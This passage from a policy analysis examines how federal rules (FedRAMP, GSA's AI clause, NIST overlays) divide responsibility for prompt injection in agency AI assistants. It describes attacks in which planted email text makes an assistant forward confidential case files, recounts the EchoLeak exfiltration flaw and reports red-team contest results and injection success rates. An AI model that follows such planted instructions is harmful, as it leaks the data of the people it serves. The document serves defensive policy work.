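A second objection is that small agencies lack people who can assess a language-model application. Under the present division, an agency can't pass this work to FedRAMP. FedRAMP holds agencies "fully responsible" for understanding how the services they use protect federal information. It also reports that inspectors general and GAO commonly fault agencies for poor monitoring.

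GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026) supports part of the objection. The audit covered two cloud systems at each of four agencies, the Departments of State, Transportation and Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration. The agencies had fully carried out continuous monitoring for only three of the eight systems. Most had a monitoring plan, but they didn't always review what the provider sent them. Service level agreements, the contract terms that set a provider's expected performance, met GAO's criteria for five of the eight.

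One agency fully followed all three practices GAO checked, including incident response, for both of its systems, and another did so for one system. GAO made 12 recommendations, none to Transportation. These results suggest that agencies can do the work under the present division, but many don't do it consistently. An earlier GAO review, from May 2023, found that none of four other agencies had fully implemented all six practices it examined.

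Staffing is part of the problem. In GAO's interviews, 10 of the 24 agencies said limited resources hindered their hiring for cloud work. An agency that can't fill an ordinary cloud security job will probably find it even harder to hire someone who can design injection tests.

These findings are only indirect evidence about AI. GAO didn't name the eight systems, so outsiders can't tell whether any used a language model. GAO cautions that its four agencies aren't a representative sample. It chose them from the 24 largest agencies, where staff shortages may be less severe than at a small commission or board. In March 2026 the inspectors general published best practices for cloud security, but based them on audits issued between 2014 and 2024, mostly before agencies widely used language models.

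k4i's *Federal Agencies Are Buying AI Fast*, a secondary account of a GAO report on 13 AI acquisitions, comes closer to the subject. It lists access to experts and continuing evaluation among the recurring difficulties, and the acquisitions included generative AI chatbots at the Air Force. But the report was about buying AI, not authorizing it. The evidence on ATOs for language-model applications is thin, and the objection rests mostly on how agencies handle ordinary cloud services.

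On the capacity problem, supporters reasonably argue that an agency that doesn't read its provider's monitoring reports might not read injection test results either, so requiring more evidence from providers wouldn't necessarily make the agency safer. Reusing the provider's assessment at least leaves a small security team more time for its own connectors and permissions.

OMB also lets agencies with similar needs pool their resources and authorize a cloud service jointly. Three small agencies that investigate complaints could share an expert and agree on which model service to use. But a joint authorization covers only the service, so each agency would still have to test its own assistant unless all three built the same one with the same tools.

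FedRAMP has eased the monitoring burden slightly. The May preview required agencies to review every ongoing report from a provider. The final rule changed this requirement to a "SHOULD", which FedRAMP defines as allowing an exception if the agency weighs the consequences and documents its decision. A short-staffed agency could therefore skip some reports without breaking the rule, but its authorizing official would have to accept the risk of missing a change that made the assistant easier to attack.

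## The view that the model provider should answer for injection

A rival view is that a model that follows a stranger's instructions is a defective product, and that the provider should answer for the defect. The safety agency decided to connect its mailbox, but it didn't choose how readily the model would follow instructions in an employer's email.

The main argument is that only the provider can fix a hosted model. If a model follows one planted instruction in 200 and the provider retrains it until it follows one in 2,000, every customer benefits at once. Agencies can add checks around the model, but each has to build its own, and the checks don't change what the model has learned. When the product is a finished assistant, the provider also runs the surrounding software, so it can fix a vulnerability there for all its customers without asking them to install anything.

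A provider may also notice attacks that no single customer would. If someone sends the same hidden sentence to twelve agencies, each agency sees one odd email, but a provider screening mail for all twelve could spot the repetition. This advantage is probably smaller in government work. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) list "eyes off" data handling among the key obligations in a June draft of GSA's contract clause for AI. The phrase generally means that a vendor's staff don't read the customer's data. An automatic filter could still flag the repeated sentence, but the staff who investigated it might not be allowed to read the mail around it.

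FedRAMP has not adopted this view for prompt injection. But its new vulnerability rules set deadlines for addressing weaknesses in certified products, and if injection counts as a weakness, providers are already responsible for part of the problem.

### Whether susceptibility to injection counts as a vulnerability

From December 7, 2026, providers must follow FedRAMP's rules on detecting and responding to vulnerabilities and its companion rules on evaluating and reporting them. FedRAMP (2026) moved the date up from June 2027 after the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a directive on June 10 that changed how agencies must prioritize security fixes. A provider that isn't ready can keep its certification until March 7, 2027 under a corrective action plan, with notice to all agencies. After that date, FedRAMP will revoke it.

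FedRAMP acknowledges that its older guidance generally dealt only with flaws like those in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalog, a public list that security scanners check against. The new rules cover every kind of weakness. FedRAMP takes its definition from federal cybersecurity law, where a vulnerability is "any attribute of hardware, software, process, or procedure" that could help defeat the controls protecting a system and its information against an unauthorized effort to harm their confidentiality, integrity or availability. FedRAMP includes misconfigurations, weak credentials, gaps in its own controls and indicators, and even out-of-date statements in the Security Decision Record, whether or not the weakness is intentional.

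A model's tendency to follow planted text fits this definition fairly well. It is an attribute of software, and it helps the employer's representative get around the agency's limits on who may see a witness file. FedRAMP's definition includes intentional weaknesses, which answers a provider's possible objection that models are supposed to follow instructions. A provider could also object that none of its own controls failed, but this would be hard to argue if its record listed an injection filter and the message got past it. The objection is stronger for a model with no filter, although the definition isn't limited to the provider's own controls.

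The rules cover only the cloud service offering, which includes the model but not a mail tool that the agency wrote. They also don't specifically require a provider to test for injection. A provider must look for vulnerabilities with appropriate techniques, and FedRAMP's examples include penetration testing, bug bounties and threat intelligence. The deadlines start when the provider evaluates a vulnerability it has detected, so none applies to an injection flaw that goes undetected because the provider never tested its model with a hostile document.

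FedRAMP limits how much a provider can gain by not looking for vulnerabilities. A provider must treat a failure in its detection process as a vulnerability. FedRAMP also recommends automatic checks on new or significantly changed resources, which would include a replacement model. An agency can also start the process by reporting a successful attack through the provider's vulnerability disclosure program.

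### One flaw on the Class D timetable

Suppose the safety agency had bought a finished assistant with a Class D certification, and on a Monday the provider's testers discovered that a certain style of email made the assistant forward case files to the sender. FedRAMP recommends that a Class D provider evaluate a vulnerability within two days of detecting it, which here means by Wednesday.

FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) requires the provider to decide whether the flaw is likely exploitable. Broadly, a flaw meets that test if a likely attacker could reach it and, if they knew about it, would probably cause harm within the offering. At a minimum, this includes any flaw that an automated system can exploit over the internet without logging in. The testers' flaw qualifies because anyone can email the agency and a program can send thousands of messages.

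The provider must also decide whether the flaw is internet-reachable, meaning that data from the public internet could trigger it, even if the vulnerable machine has no route to the internet itself. FedRAMP gives the example of SQL injection against a database on a private network, where the attacker's text arrives through a web application. An outside email that enters the prompt of a model on an isolated server is a close parallel. A cached page in OpenAI's offline search would probably count as well, because the page came from the internet.

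The provider then assigns the flaw a Potential Agency Impact N-rating (PAIN), FedRAMP's scale from N0 to N5. An N4 flaw could have a debilitating effect on one agency or a disruptive effect on several. The theft of one witness file would probably rate only N2, however much it could harm the witness, because FedRAMP classes the compromise of an extremely limited amount and type of data as a narrow effect. But the same style of email might work repeatedly at several agencies and expose large amounts of data, which would justify N4.

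The rating makes a big difference to the deadline. The table gives FedRAMP's timeframes for Class D, counted from the evaluation.

| Impact rating | Likely exploitable and internet-reachable | Likely exploitable, not internet-reachable | Not likely exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| N5 | 12 hours | 1 day | 8 days |
| N4 | 2 days | 8 days | 32 days |
| N3 | 8 days | 16 days | 64 days |
| N2 | 24 days | 96 days | 192 days |

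At N4, the provider should bring the flaw down to a lower rating by Friday. If it had decided that the flaw wasn't internet-reachable, it would have until Thursday of the following week. A Class C provider would have four days, or eight if the flaw wasn't internet-reachable.

FedRAMP notes that a flaw should no longer count as internet-reachable once the provider intercepts or sanitizes the triggering data before the vulnerable resource processes it. This makes sense for SQL injection, which programmers can reliably prevent. But a prompt injection filter misses some attacks, and the attacker can keep rewording the message. A provider that reclassified the flaw as soon as it turned on a filter would gain six days, possibly without stopping the next attack. FedRAMP's note is about preventing exploitation, so a filter that often fails shouldn't qualify, but the provider makes the initial judgment.

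All of these timeframes are recommendations, which FedRAMP marks with "SHOULD", but FedRAMP called them maximums in its June notice and urged providers to work much faster. A provider that falls behind has to explain the delay in the report it must issue to agencies at least monthly. Some companies said they lacked the resources to fix exploitable flaws within days. FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, responded publicly that a company that can't fix dangerous flaws quickly shouldn't sell to agencies at all, according to SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026).

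The category also affects incident reporting. FedRAMP recommends that Class C and D providers treat a likely exploitable, internet-reachable flaw rated N4 or N5 as a reportable incident until they reduce it to N3 or below. Agencies would then receive an incident report about the forwarding flaw even if no attacker had used it. If the flaw weren't internet-reachable, the recommendation would apply only to Class D providers and only at N5. If it were rated N4, agencies might first learn of it from the monthly report.

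### Mitigating a weakness that no one can remove

FedRAMP distinguishes remediation from mitigation. A provider remediates a vulnerability by eliminating it, so that tests no longer detect it. Full mitigation leaves the vulnerability in place but makes either the likelihood or the impact of exploitation negligible. Partial mitigation reduces the likelihood or impact but leaves some risk.

The provider has to lower the impact rating to meet the timetable. Retraining mainly lowers the likelihood that an attack will succeed, and a provider is unlikely to retrain and test a large model in two days. By Friday it would more likely turn off forwarding or require an officer to approve each attachment. The agency could do the same if the product had the necessary settings. Only the provider can retrain the model, but in an emergency that ability may matter less than its control over the assistant's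 tools, control that it sometimes shares with the customer.

No provider can remediate prompt injection in general, because a model reads instructions and data in the same sequence. A provider can remediate the testers' finding by training or filtering until that style of email stops working. Its remediation record will therefore depend on what it counts as one vulnerability. If it opens a separate entry for each successful attack, it can close most entries quickly, even as attackers find new wording, but it may never close a single entry for the model's general susceptibility. FedRAMP recommends grouping affected resources when this makes the response more effective, but it doesn't address this choice.

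If a provider doesn't intend to fully mitigate or remediate a vulnerability, or won't do so within 192 days of evaluating it, FedRAMP's rules classify it as an accepted vulnerability. The provider must report the current impact rating, whether the vulnerability is likely exploitable and internet-reachable, and why it accepted the vulnerability, but no longer has to give a target date for the next reduction.

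Such an entry could be very useful to the agency's authorizing official, because it would record that the model remained open to injection and how serious the provider considered the problem. But many agencies might not read it, because FedRAMP suggests that they generally review only overdue and accepted vulnerabilities rated above N2, unless the provider recommends mitigations or the agency's system carries higher risk. A provider could keep the entry below that threshold by rating injection N2, on the theory that each attack exposes only one file.

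Even an agency that read the entry might be unable to reproduce the attack. Providers must give agencies enough information to make decisions about risk, but they must not irresponsibly disclose details that would probably lead to exploitation. The exact wording of a successful injection is one of those details, and the agency would need it to test its own tools.

### EchoLeak and the agency's own connector

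Microsoft repaired EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim Security, a security company, reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025 and disclosed it publicly that June. An attacker could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and put internal information into a web address that the employee's browser loaded automatically, so the employee didn't have to click anything. Microsoft said it knew of no affected customers.

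EchoLeak supports the view that the vendor of a finished assistant should be responsible for fixing it. Microsoft controlled the retrieval of the email, the filter that missed the instructions and the display of the answer, so it could break the attack at several points. Its customers could not change any of that software. Microsoft's repair blocked one route for stealing data but didn't make Copilot immune to planted text.

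The safety agency's provider could do less, because the agency wrote the mail connector and the sending tool. If the agency reported the attack, the provider could use it to train later models or improve its filter, but the provider couldn't add a recipient check to the agency's program.

FedRAMP's definitions also give the provider less reason to hurry. FedRAMP treats a flaw as likely exploitable if an attacker could cause harm within the offering, but the witness file went from the agency's case system to the agency's mail server. The model received only the file's name. Because the agency never supplied the file itself to the cloud service, the file wasn't federal customer data under FedRAMP's definition, and the provider could leave its loss out of the impact rating.

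If the agency had bought a finished assistant whose connector fetched the same file, the loss would count. The same weakness in the same model could therefore have a two-day deadline in one product and a much longer one in another.

### What GSA's AI clause adds

An agency can also assign duties through its contract. GSA issued a standard AI clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, as a class deviation, which lets GSA use it before formal rulemaking. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, gives October 19, 2026 as the effective date. The clause covers purchases of chatbots, agentic systems and similar products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. Contracting officers may add it to existing contracts.

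The clause gives the government the right to run automated assessments of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government," according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. An agency could reasonably use this right to send the model hundreds of planted instructions. Because the agency would run the test itself, it wouldn't be asking for the extra evidence that FedRAMP restricts. But testing is optional, so an agency without testers may never do it.

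A contractor must also tell the government within seven calendar days about any change that materially decreases the model's safety guardrails or behavioral constraints. This requirement could cover a change that FedRAMP lets a provider make without notice, such as loosening an injection filter. However, a contractor that doesn't measure the model's resistance to injection may not know that a change has reduced it.

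The clause gives contractors 72 hours to notify the contracting officer of a material violation of its terms. A successful injection isn't necessarily a violation, since a contractor could handle the government's data exactly as promised and still supply a model that followed instructions in a hostile email. BDO's *Proposed GSAR 552.239-7001*, a consultancy's summary of early draft provisions, describes a different duty, to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA within 72 hours. That duty would apply to an attack even if the contractor had broken no other promise. An agency that wants to hear about injections should define them as reportable events in its contract.

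Under another term, when compliance depends on how the agency configures and deploys the model, the contractor must supply guidance, documentation and the technical capability to comply. For example, if protecting government data required a limit on outgoing attachments, the agency could argue that the contractor had to make one available, though the agency would still have to turn it on.

GSA's June draft of the clause excluded models embedded in common commercial products such as word processors, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* (2026). The final clause expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools. This change matters for injection because those tools routinely read text written by outsiders.

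The June draft also tied duties to a company's role as the model's developer, operator, integrator or service provider. Those roles could have been a starting point for dividing responsibility for injection. Nvidia argued over the summer that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." PSC (2026), a contractors' association, called the draft's duties for developers of open-weight models unworkable. GSA then dropped the roles and now passes duties down to subcontractors that handle government data.

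Nvidia's principle works well for confidentiality, because a developer that never receives an agency's data can't leak it. It works less well for injection, because the developer's training affects how readily the model follows planted text even if the developer never sees the agency's mail. Under that principle, an agency that downloads an open-weight model may have a contract that places no duties on the company that trained it.

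Vendors and critics mostly argued about matters other than injection, so their reactions to GSA's AI clause give little indication of whether vendors would accept a duty to prevent it. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia, among others, objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI and to the draft's "unbiased AI principles." After GSA issued the final clause, Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, quoted the Center for Democracy & Technology as calling it a significant improvement. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's legal director objected to the government's right to test for "unsolicited ideological content," a term that different people could read very differently. The Alliance for Digital Innovation also saw improvements but warned that parts of the clause could still make it harder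 for technology companies to sell to the government.

### Permissions the provider does not set

Providers respond that they can't secure permissions they don't set. The advice that AWS, Microsoft and OpenAI publish for customers is consistent with this position. A provider can't know that an employer's representative is allowed to receive a hearing notice but not a witness file. If it had to answer for every file sent to the wrong person, it might refuse to let its model send mail at all, and agencies would have less reason to set permissions carefully.

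This is a good answer about permissions, but it doesn't excuse the model's response to the hostile email. Narrow permissions limit what a planted instruction can do once the model follows it, but they don't make the model less likely to follow it.

The answer also creates a difficulty under FedRAMP's impact ratings, because a provider that doesn't know what its customers have connected to the model can't easily estimate how much harm an injection could do. In its definitions, FedRAMP tells providers to treat an unknown effect on customers as debilitating until proven otherwise. A flaw that affects more than one agency would then be rated N5 and, at Class D, have a 12-hour timeframe. Providers would probably resist a reading that made almost every new injection an emergency.

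A provider could reduce the uncertainty by restricting what its product does by default. FedRAMP already recommends design choices that lower the risk from vulnerabilities by default. For example, a vendor of a finished assistant could ship the mail tool so that it only saves drafts until an administrator turns on sending. The provider would then have a better basis for its impact rating, and the agency would have to decide whether its officers needed an assistant that could send mail on its own.

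## The view that new controls and tests are needed

A third view is that moving responsibility between the agency and the provider won't solve the problem, because neither has to test for injection. Even if the provider became fully responsible, its assessor could assess the same controls without testing the model on a hostile document, and the safety agency's authorizing official could still sign an ATO for an assistant that nobody had tested for injection.

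The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a research institute in Washington, makes this argument in detail in *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a public comment to NIST. FDD argues that federal security frameworks assume software that only executes predefined instructions, while an AI agent chooses which tools to use. It would update those frameworks rather than replace them. It asks NIST to add procedures for AI agents to SP 800-53A, the manual for assessing the controls in SP 800-53. It also wants federal penetration tests to cover prompt injection explicitly, both at the initial authorization and after significant changes to the model or its configuration. If the safety agency's provider replaced its model, someone would have to test the assistant for prompt injection again.

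FDD also proposes a national testing service for agencies that have no testers of their own. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would set it up, with the Energy Department's laboratories as likely partners. This would ease the staffing problem that weakens the case for leaving the work to agencies.

FDD's evidence comes mostly from outside government. It cites a security firm that found 824 malicious add-ons among roughly 10,700 on a public marketplace for AI agents. None of its examples is a prompt injection against a federal agency's AI assistant. The case for new tests therefore rests on gaps in the current rules rather than on recorded federal losses.

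FDD also partly agrees with those who would leave the burden on agencies. It says that most failures of AI agents are "authority failures," in which someone let the agent do something it should never have been able to do. It recommends starting from the outcomes an organization can't permit and working back to their possible causes. At the safety agency, a tester would start with a witness's name reaching the employer, then look for any message that could cause that.

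NIST accepts at least that the division of duties is unfinished. In May 2026, it held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), its November bulletin on the resulting report, lists clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users as future work.

### NIST's control overlays

New federal guidance is most likely to come from NIST's overlay project. An overlay adapts the SP 800-53 controls to a particular kind of system. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 proposing five use cases. The table matches them to the workplace safety agency and gives their status on NIST's project page at the start of December 2026.

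| Use case | Who would probably use it in the example | Published so far |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting and using a generative assistant | The agency, if the assistant only answered questions | Concept paper |
| Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | No one | Concept paper and annotated outline |
| Using a single AI agent | The agency, because its assistant can send mail | Concept paper |
| Using several AI agents together | The agency, if it linked assistants to one another | Concept paper |
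| Security controls for AI developers | The company that trained the model | Concept paper |

The project is behind schedule. NIST aimed to issue a public draft of the first overlay early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), released in January, was only an annotated outline of two planned documents: an overview of the method and the overlay for predictive AI. NIST asked for comments by February 13 so it could consider them for the first public draft. By December, NIST had renamed the project but still listed no public draft for any of the five overlays.

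NIST also started with predictive models, the use case that matters least for prompt injection. These models typically score or classify data, for example to estimate which workplaces most need an inspection, and most of them don't follow written instructions. In March, FDD asked NIST to prioritize the two overlays for AI agents and to publish interim guidance for agencies that couldn't wait. Nine months later, the project page showed neither the agent overlays nor any interim guidance.

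The use cases divide duties only roughly, between the developer of a model and the organizations that use one. A developer would therefore eventually get its own list of controls. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) describes a plan to build that list by mapping SP 800-53 to two existing documents for AI developers, one on secure software development and one on preventing misuse. FDD complains that the software development document covers only the model, not how organizations deploy it.

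No use case specifically covers a company that builds an application on someone else's model and sells it to an agency. A vendor of a finished assistant might need parts of two overlays, and its customer would have to work out which parts remained for the customer to handle. The safety agency would find this easier because it both built and uses its application.

Organizations can choose which of NIST's suggestions to adopt. FedRAMP could require providers to follow an overlay by writing it into its rules, but neither FedRAMP nor the Defense Department has a finished one to adopt. Under FedRAMP's 2026 rules, assessors check Rev5 services against the ordinary SP 800-53 controls. The Defense Department's AI tailoring guide came out a month before NIST's concept paper.

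### What FedRAMP's penetration testers attack

FedRAMP's most detailed instructions for penetration testers date from June 30, 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. FedRAMP (2022) made six kinds of attack mandatory:

- phishing emails to the provider's administrators and their managers
- attacks on the service from the internet
- attacks from a customer's account on the provider's management systems
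- attacks from one customer's account on another's
- attacks through a mobile app, if the service has one
- attacks through software that customers install, if they need it to use the service

FedRAMP didn't mention language models or how they behave, but it required a phishing test that is close to what an injection test would involve. The assessor sends deceptive emails to the provider's employees and counts how many click a link or enter a password. The provider lets the emails past its filters because the purpose is to test the people. An injection test would send deceptive emails to the model and count how often it complied. FedRAMP didn't require such a test for software that reads mail on a customer's behalf.

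A tester could still use an injection in some of the other attacks. For example, a planted instruction that made the model reveal a second customer's files would belong under the fourth. The employer's message is harder to place, since it targets neither another customer nor the provider's management systems. It could count as an attack from the internet, though FedRAMP described that category mainly as attacking the service's public addresses and testing within the application or database. Assessors could add attacks they thought appropriate, and an authorizing official could ask for more. An assessor who knew about injection could therefore have included it, but the guidance didn't require it.

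The testers also don't use an agency's own account. To test for attacks between customers, FedRAMP tells the provider to give the assessor two full customer accounts on the live service. These accounts wouldn't contain the safety agency's case files, standing instructions or mail tool. Testers must stay inside the provider's boundary and need documented permission to test anything that belongs to a third party.

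For attacks from the internet, FedRAMP also has testers bypass firewalls and "software-based security controls". If an assessor applied this rule to an injection filter, the test would measure the model without its filter. That result is useful, but customers would see fewer successful attacks with the filter on, so the assessor would need to tell the agency whether it was on during the test.

It isn't clear how far the 2022 guidance still applies. FedRAMP (2026) has said since June 24 that the materials on its legacy site are for reference only. That month it also announced, in *Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs (RFC-0026 through RFC-0030)* (2026), that it was removing nearly all of its own additions to the Rev5 controls. CA-8, the penetration testing control, now leaves the provider to specify how often it tests and which systems. FedRAMP's *Assessment, Authorization, and Monitoring*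 adds only that penetration testing is part of vulnerability detection and follows the rules for it.

Elevate's *FedRAMP Penetration Testing*, a guide from a consultancy that sells help with such testing, says the change means that the fixed list of attacks no longer determines the scope. It advises providers to test everything in the boundary that an attacker could realistically reach, which for a model service should include the model. This is advice to clients, though, and a provider could choose a narrower scope.

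The rules may differ for Defense Department services. *CA-8 Penetration Testing*, an unofficial reference page from myctrl.tools, lists testing at least once a year for IL4, IL5 and IL6 and refers testers to FedRAMP's penetration test guidance. If that page is current, an assessor could be testing an IL5 chatbot against a list of attacks that predates ChatGPT.

### What the 2026 rules ask of assessors

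FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires an independent assessment every year for services at Classes B, C and D. The assessor must verify that the provider implemented the measures it documented, and then validate that those measures work. In FedRAMP's firewall example, the provider first shows that the blocking rules are in place, and then that they block traffic. Assessors must examine the technical measures themselves, including code where appropriate, not just documents or screenshots.

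This could produce good evidence about injection. If a provider documented an injection filter as one of its measures, the assessor would have to check that it was running and worked. The natural test is to send the service several hundred planted instructions and count how many get past the filter. The provider would then have to include the assessor's summary in its Security Decision Record, where every agency customer could read it.

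The assessor starts from what the provider has documented. If a provider claims no defense against prompt injection, the assessor has nothing to validate, so a provider with a mediocre filter could face more scrutiny than one with no filter.

The yearly list of controls for Rev5 services is also uneven. It includes independent penetration testing, red team exercises and input validation (SI-10) at Classes C and D, but only basic penetration testing at Class B. AC-4, the control on information flow that failed when the witness file left the safety agency, isn't on the yearly list for any class. An assessor may check it only once every three years, though FedRAMP recommends assessing every control every year.

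Assessors of 20x services must cover all the Key Security Indicators each year, but none of the indicators measures how a model behaves. On October 13 FedRAMP linked CA-8, the penetration testing control, and its two enhancements to the rule on finding vulnerabilities, at least for 20x services at Class B. Penetration testing is only one of the "appropriate techniques" in that rule, so a provider could argue that it met the rule without a penetration test.

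An assessor could use the same rule to ask for more. In a guide to performing assessments, FedRAMP says that assessors must examine every applicable rule and that the work involves "more than checking that the right words appear in a package." An assessor could reasonably conclude that a provider's techniques aren't appropriate for a language model if none of them involves hostile text. The current rules allow assessors to insist on an injection test but don't require them to do so.

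### Whether the agency tests its own system

Only the agency can run a penetration test on the whole assembled application. CA-8 applies to its system too, and the agency must fill in the same two blanks, how often to test and what to test. The safety agency could commit to testing its public web servers every year, or to attacking the assistant through planted mail before launch and after every model change. Both would satisfy the control's wording, but only the second would test the assistant against an attack like the employer's message.

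NIST's baselines include CA-8, the penetration testing control, only for high-impact systems, so some agencies don't have to define a test at all. If the safety agency rated its assistant moderate, the assistant would get no penetration test unless the agency added one. The provider would still have to test its own service, since FedRAMP requires CA-8 even at Class B. An agency could easily see that test in the provider's package and assume it covered the assistant.

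CA-2, the control on assessments, gives the authorizing official a better way to require tests for prompt injection. It calls for assessing whether the controls in the system "and its environment of operation" produce the desired outcome. The authorizing official or a representative must approve the assessment plan before the assessment begins. An official who knew about prompt injection could reject a plan that didn't include a test with a hostile email. Agencies rarely publish these plans, so outsiders can't tell how many officials do this.

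### The GCC High authorization

Even a well-written requirement helps only if someone enforces it. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”* (Dudley and Burke, 2026), an investigation by the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, examines how FedRAMP authorized Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a set of Microsoft cloud services for sensitive government information. It reports that the review lasted nearly five years and that, from 2020 onward, reviewers asked for diagrams. They wanted to know how Microsoft protected information as it moved between servers, and they said Microsoft never fully explained it.

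According to an internal government report from late 2024, a "lack of proper detailed security documentation" left reviewers without confidence in their assessment of the system's overall security. FedRAMP authorized the product anyway, with a kind of "buyer beware" notice for agencies, according to the investigation quoted in *On Microsoft’s Lousy Cloud Security* (Schneier, 2026).

Agencies could use GCC High while FedRAMP was still reviewing it, so it spread through the government and the defense industry. According to Dudley and Burke, the reviewers decided they had little choice but to approve it, largely because so much of Washington already relied on it. The missing documents had little to do with the decision.

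The investigation also raised doubts about the assessors' independence. ProPublica had reported earlier that FedRAMP and the Defense Department both rely on assessment firms hired and paid by the companies they assess. Microsoft, for example, said it used a firm called Kratos to guide it through the initial authorizations and carry out the annual assessments afterward. *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) applies the same concern to the government's adoption of AI.

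Microsoft calls the reporting flawed and says that GCC High went through a "comprehensive and exhaustive technical review" by agencies, accredited assessors and the FedRAMP office. It also says the service has continuous monitoring and an annual audit. Microsoft's account is hard to reconcile with the internal report that ProPublica obtained, in which government reviewers said they lacked the documents to judge the system.

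The "buyer beware" notice fits FedRAMP's position that each agency accepts its own risk. FedRAMP's assessor rules, published three months after the article, also address part of the criticism. A provider can't change the meaning of an assessor's findings, and the assessor has to check that it hasn't. FedRAMP tells assessors to report disagreements plainly and to stay independent enough of the provider to challenge its claims.

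The provider still chooses the assessor in nearly every case. FedRAMP can assess a service itself, but only one that it has explicitly prioritized, and it calls this "extremely rare." For prompt injection, the provider's choice matters most where the rules leave the scope of testing open. An assessor who proposes a week of attacks on the model would charge the client more and might report an embarrassing result. A competing firm might not propose the attacks. Financial auditors work under a similar arrangement, and many do honest work, but they have more detailed standards to cite when a client objects.

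The GCC High case shows that a service can be authorized at FedRAMP's highest level while basic questions about it remain open. That is one more reason not to treat a Class D certification as proof that a service was tested for injection. The case is about the architecture of a large cloud, though, not injection, and the decision came before the 2026 rules. It also involves a single product from an unusually powerful vendor, so it doesn't show that most certifications leave such questions open.

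The case is also awkward for supporters of new controls. The reviewers already had the right to ask for the diagrams and did so repeatedly, but they had no practical way to refuse a product that agencies were already using. A new injection test could run into the same problem. If an assessor found that a popular assistant often followed planted instructions, FedRAMP would have to consider withdrawing a tool that many federal employees used every day. FedRAMP could more easily insist on the test before a service became widely used.

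### The case against adding controls

Opponents of new controls argue that the existing ones already cover injection if people read them properly. An agency can't enforce least privilege (AC-6) without limiting what its assistant can do, and a red team exercise (CA-8(2)) should use whatever methods a real attacker would. FedRAMP's vulnerability rules cover every kind of weakness in a certified service. These opponents see the problem as a shortage of people who understand language models, which more requirements won't fix.

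FedRAMP's second argument comes from its own experience with Rev5, where for years it set specific values for many controls, such as how often a provider had to perform a task. In its June notice, FedRAMP said that providers had come to treat these minimums as maximums. If it required a task every 30 days, providers aimed for 30 days, even when their commercial service might do it daily. FedRAMP therefore removed most of the values and told providers to record what they actually do.

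The same thing could easily happen with injection tests. Suppose FedRAMP published a standard set of 500 planted instructions and required every model to resist 99 percent of them. Providers would train their models on those 500, and within a year nearly every model would pass, but an attacker could still write an instruction that wasn't in the set.

This objection is strong against a fixed test with a pass mark but much weaker against a requirement to test at all. FedRAMP could require assessors to attack the model with methods they choose and to report what they tried and how often it worked. Providers would then have no minimum score to aim at. The results would be harder to compare across services, since a good model would look worse when tested by a skilled assessor than by a careless one, but an agency would still learn more from them than from a package with no test.

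The argument from existing controls has a similar weakness. Read broadly, the controls cover prompt injection, but the provider and the agency each fill in the details the controls leave open, and each can in good faith choose a narrow scope. When FedRAMP proposed changes to this family of controls in the spring, it said the overall package was meant to lower the burden on providers, and it proposed nothing new for CA-8. The final version gives providers even more freedom over what to test. Providers that already take injection seriously, and so are the least likely to need a rule, may use that freedom well.

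FedRAMP may be able to specify the test without adding a control. In its June notice, FedRAMP said it will replace the customer responsibility matrix with the Secure Configuration Guide and work with agencies on standard baselines that "clearly separate the responsibilities." Such a baseline could state who sends the hostile email, to which system, and who reads the result. FedRAMP didn't say whether the baselines will cover AI.

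## Which layer can stop an injection

The three views disagree partly over a factual question, whether a provider can train a model to ignore planted instructions almost every time. If it can, it makes sense to hold the provider responsible, and agencies could learn most of what they need to know from a standard test of the model. If attackers still have a realistic chance after training, the safety agency has to design its assistant so that the witness file stays where it is even when the model obeys the employer's message.

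Three layers could stop that message. The model could ignore the instruction, a filter could catch it, or the program that runs the mail tool could block the file from being sent. The provider trains the model, and whoever writes the application, here the safety agency, controls the program. Either side can run a filter.

### How often models follow planted instructions

Gray Swan, a security company, ran a large public contest with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. Participants had to hijack an AI agent without its user noticing. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and that attacks succeeded against every model. Participants averaged nearly 600 attacks each, which gave them many chances to learn from failed attempts. Dziemian,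 Lin and colleagues (2026) wrote up the results with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

Gray Swan also turns attacks from its contests into a benchmark, keeping those that worked on several models. Anthropic publishes the results in its system cards, the reports developers issue on tests of a new model. The benchmark's July 2026 version had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and the September version had 37 and 1,804. In the scenarios, an attacker uses an injection to try to make the model do something irreversible, such as leak private data or send money. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts.

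| Model | July version | September version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | – |

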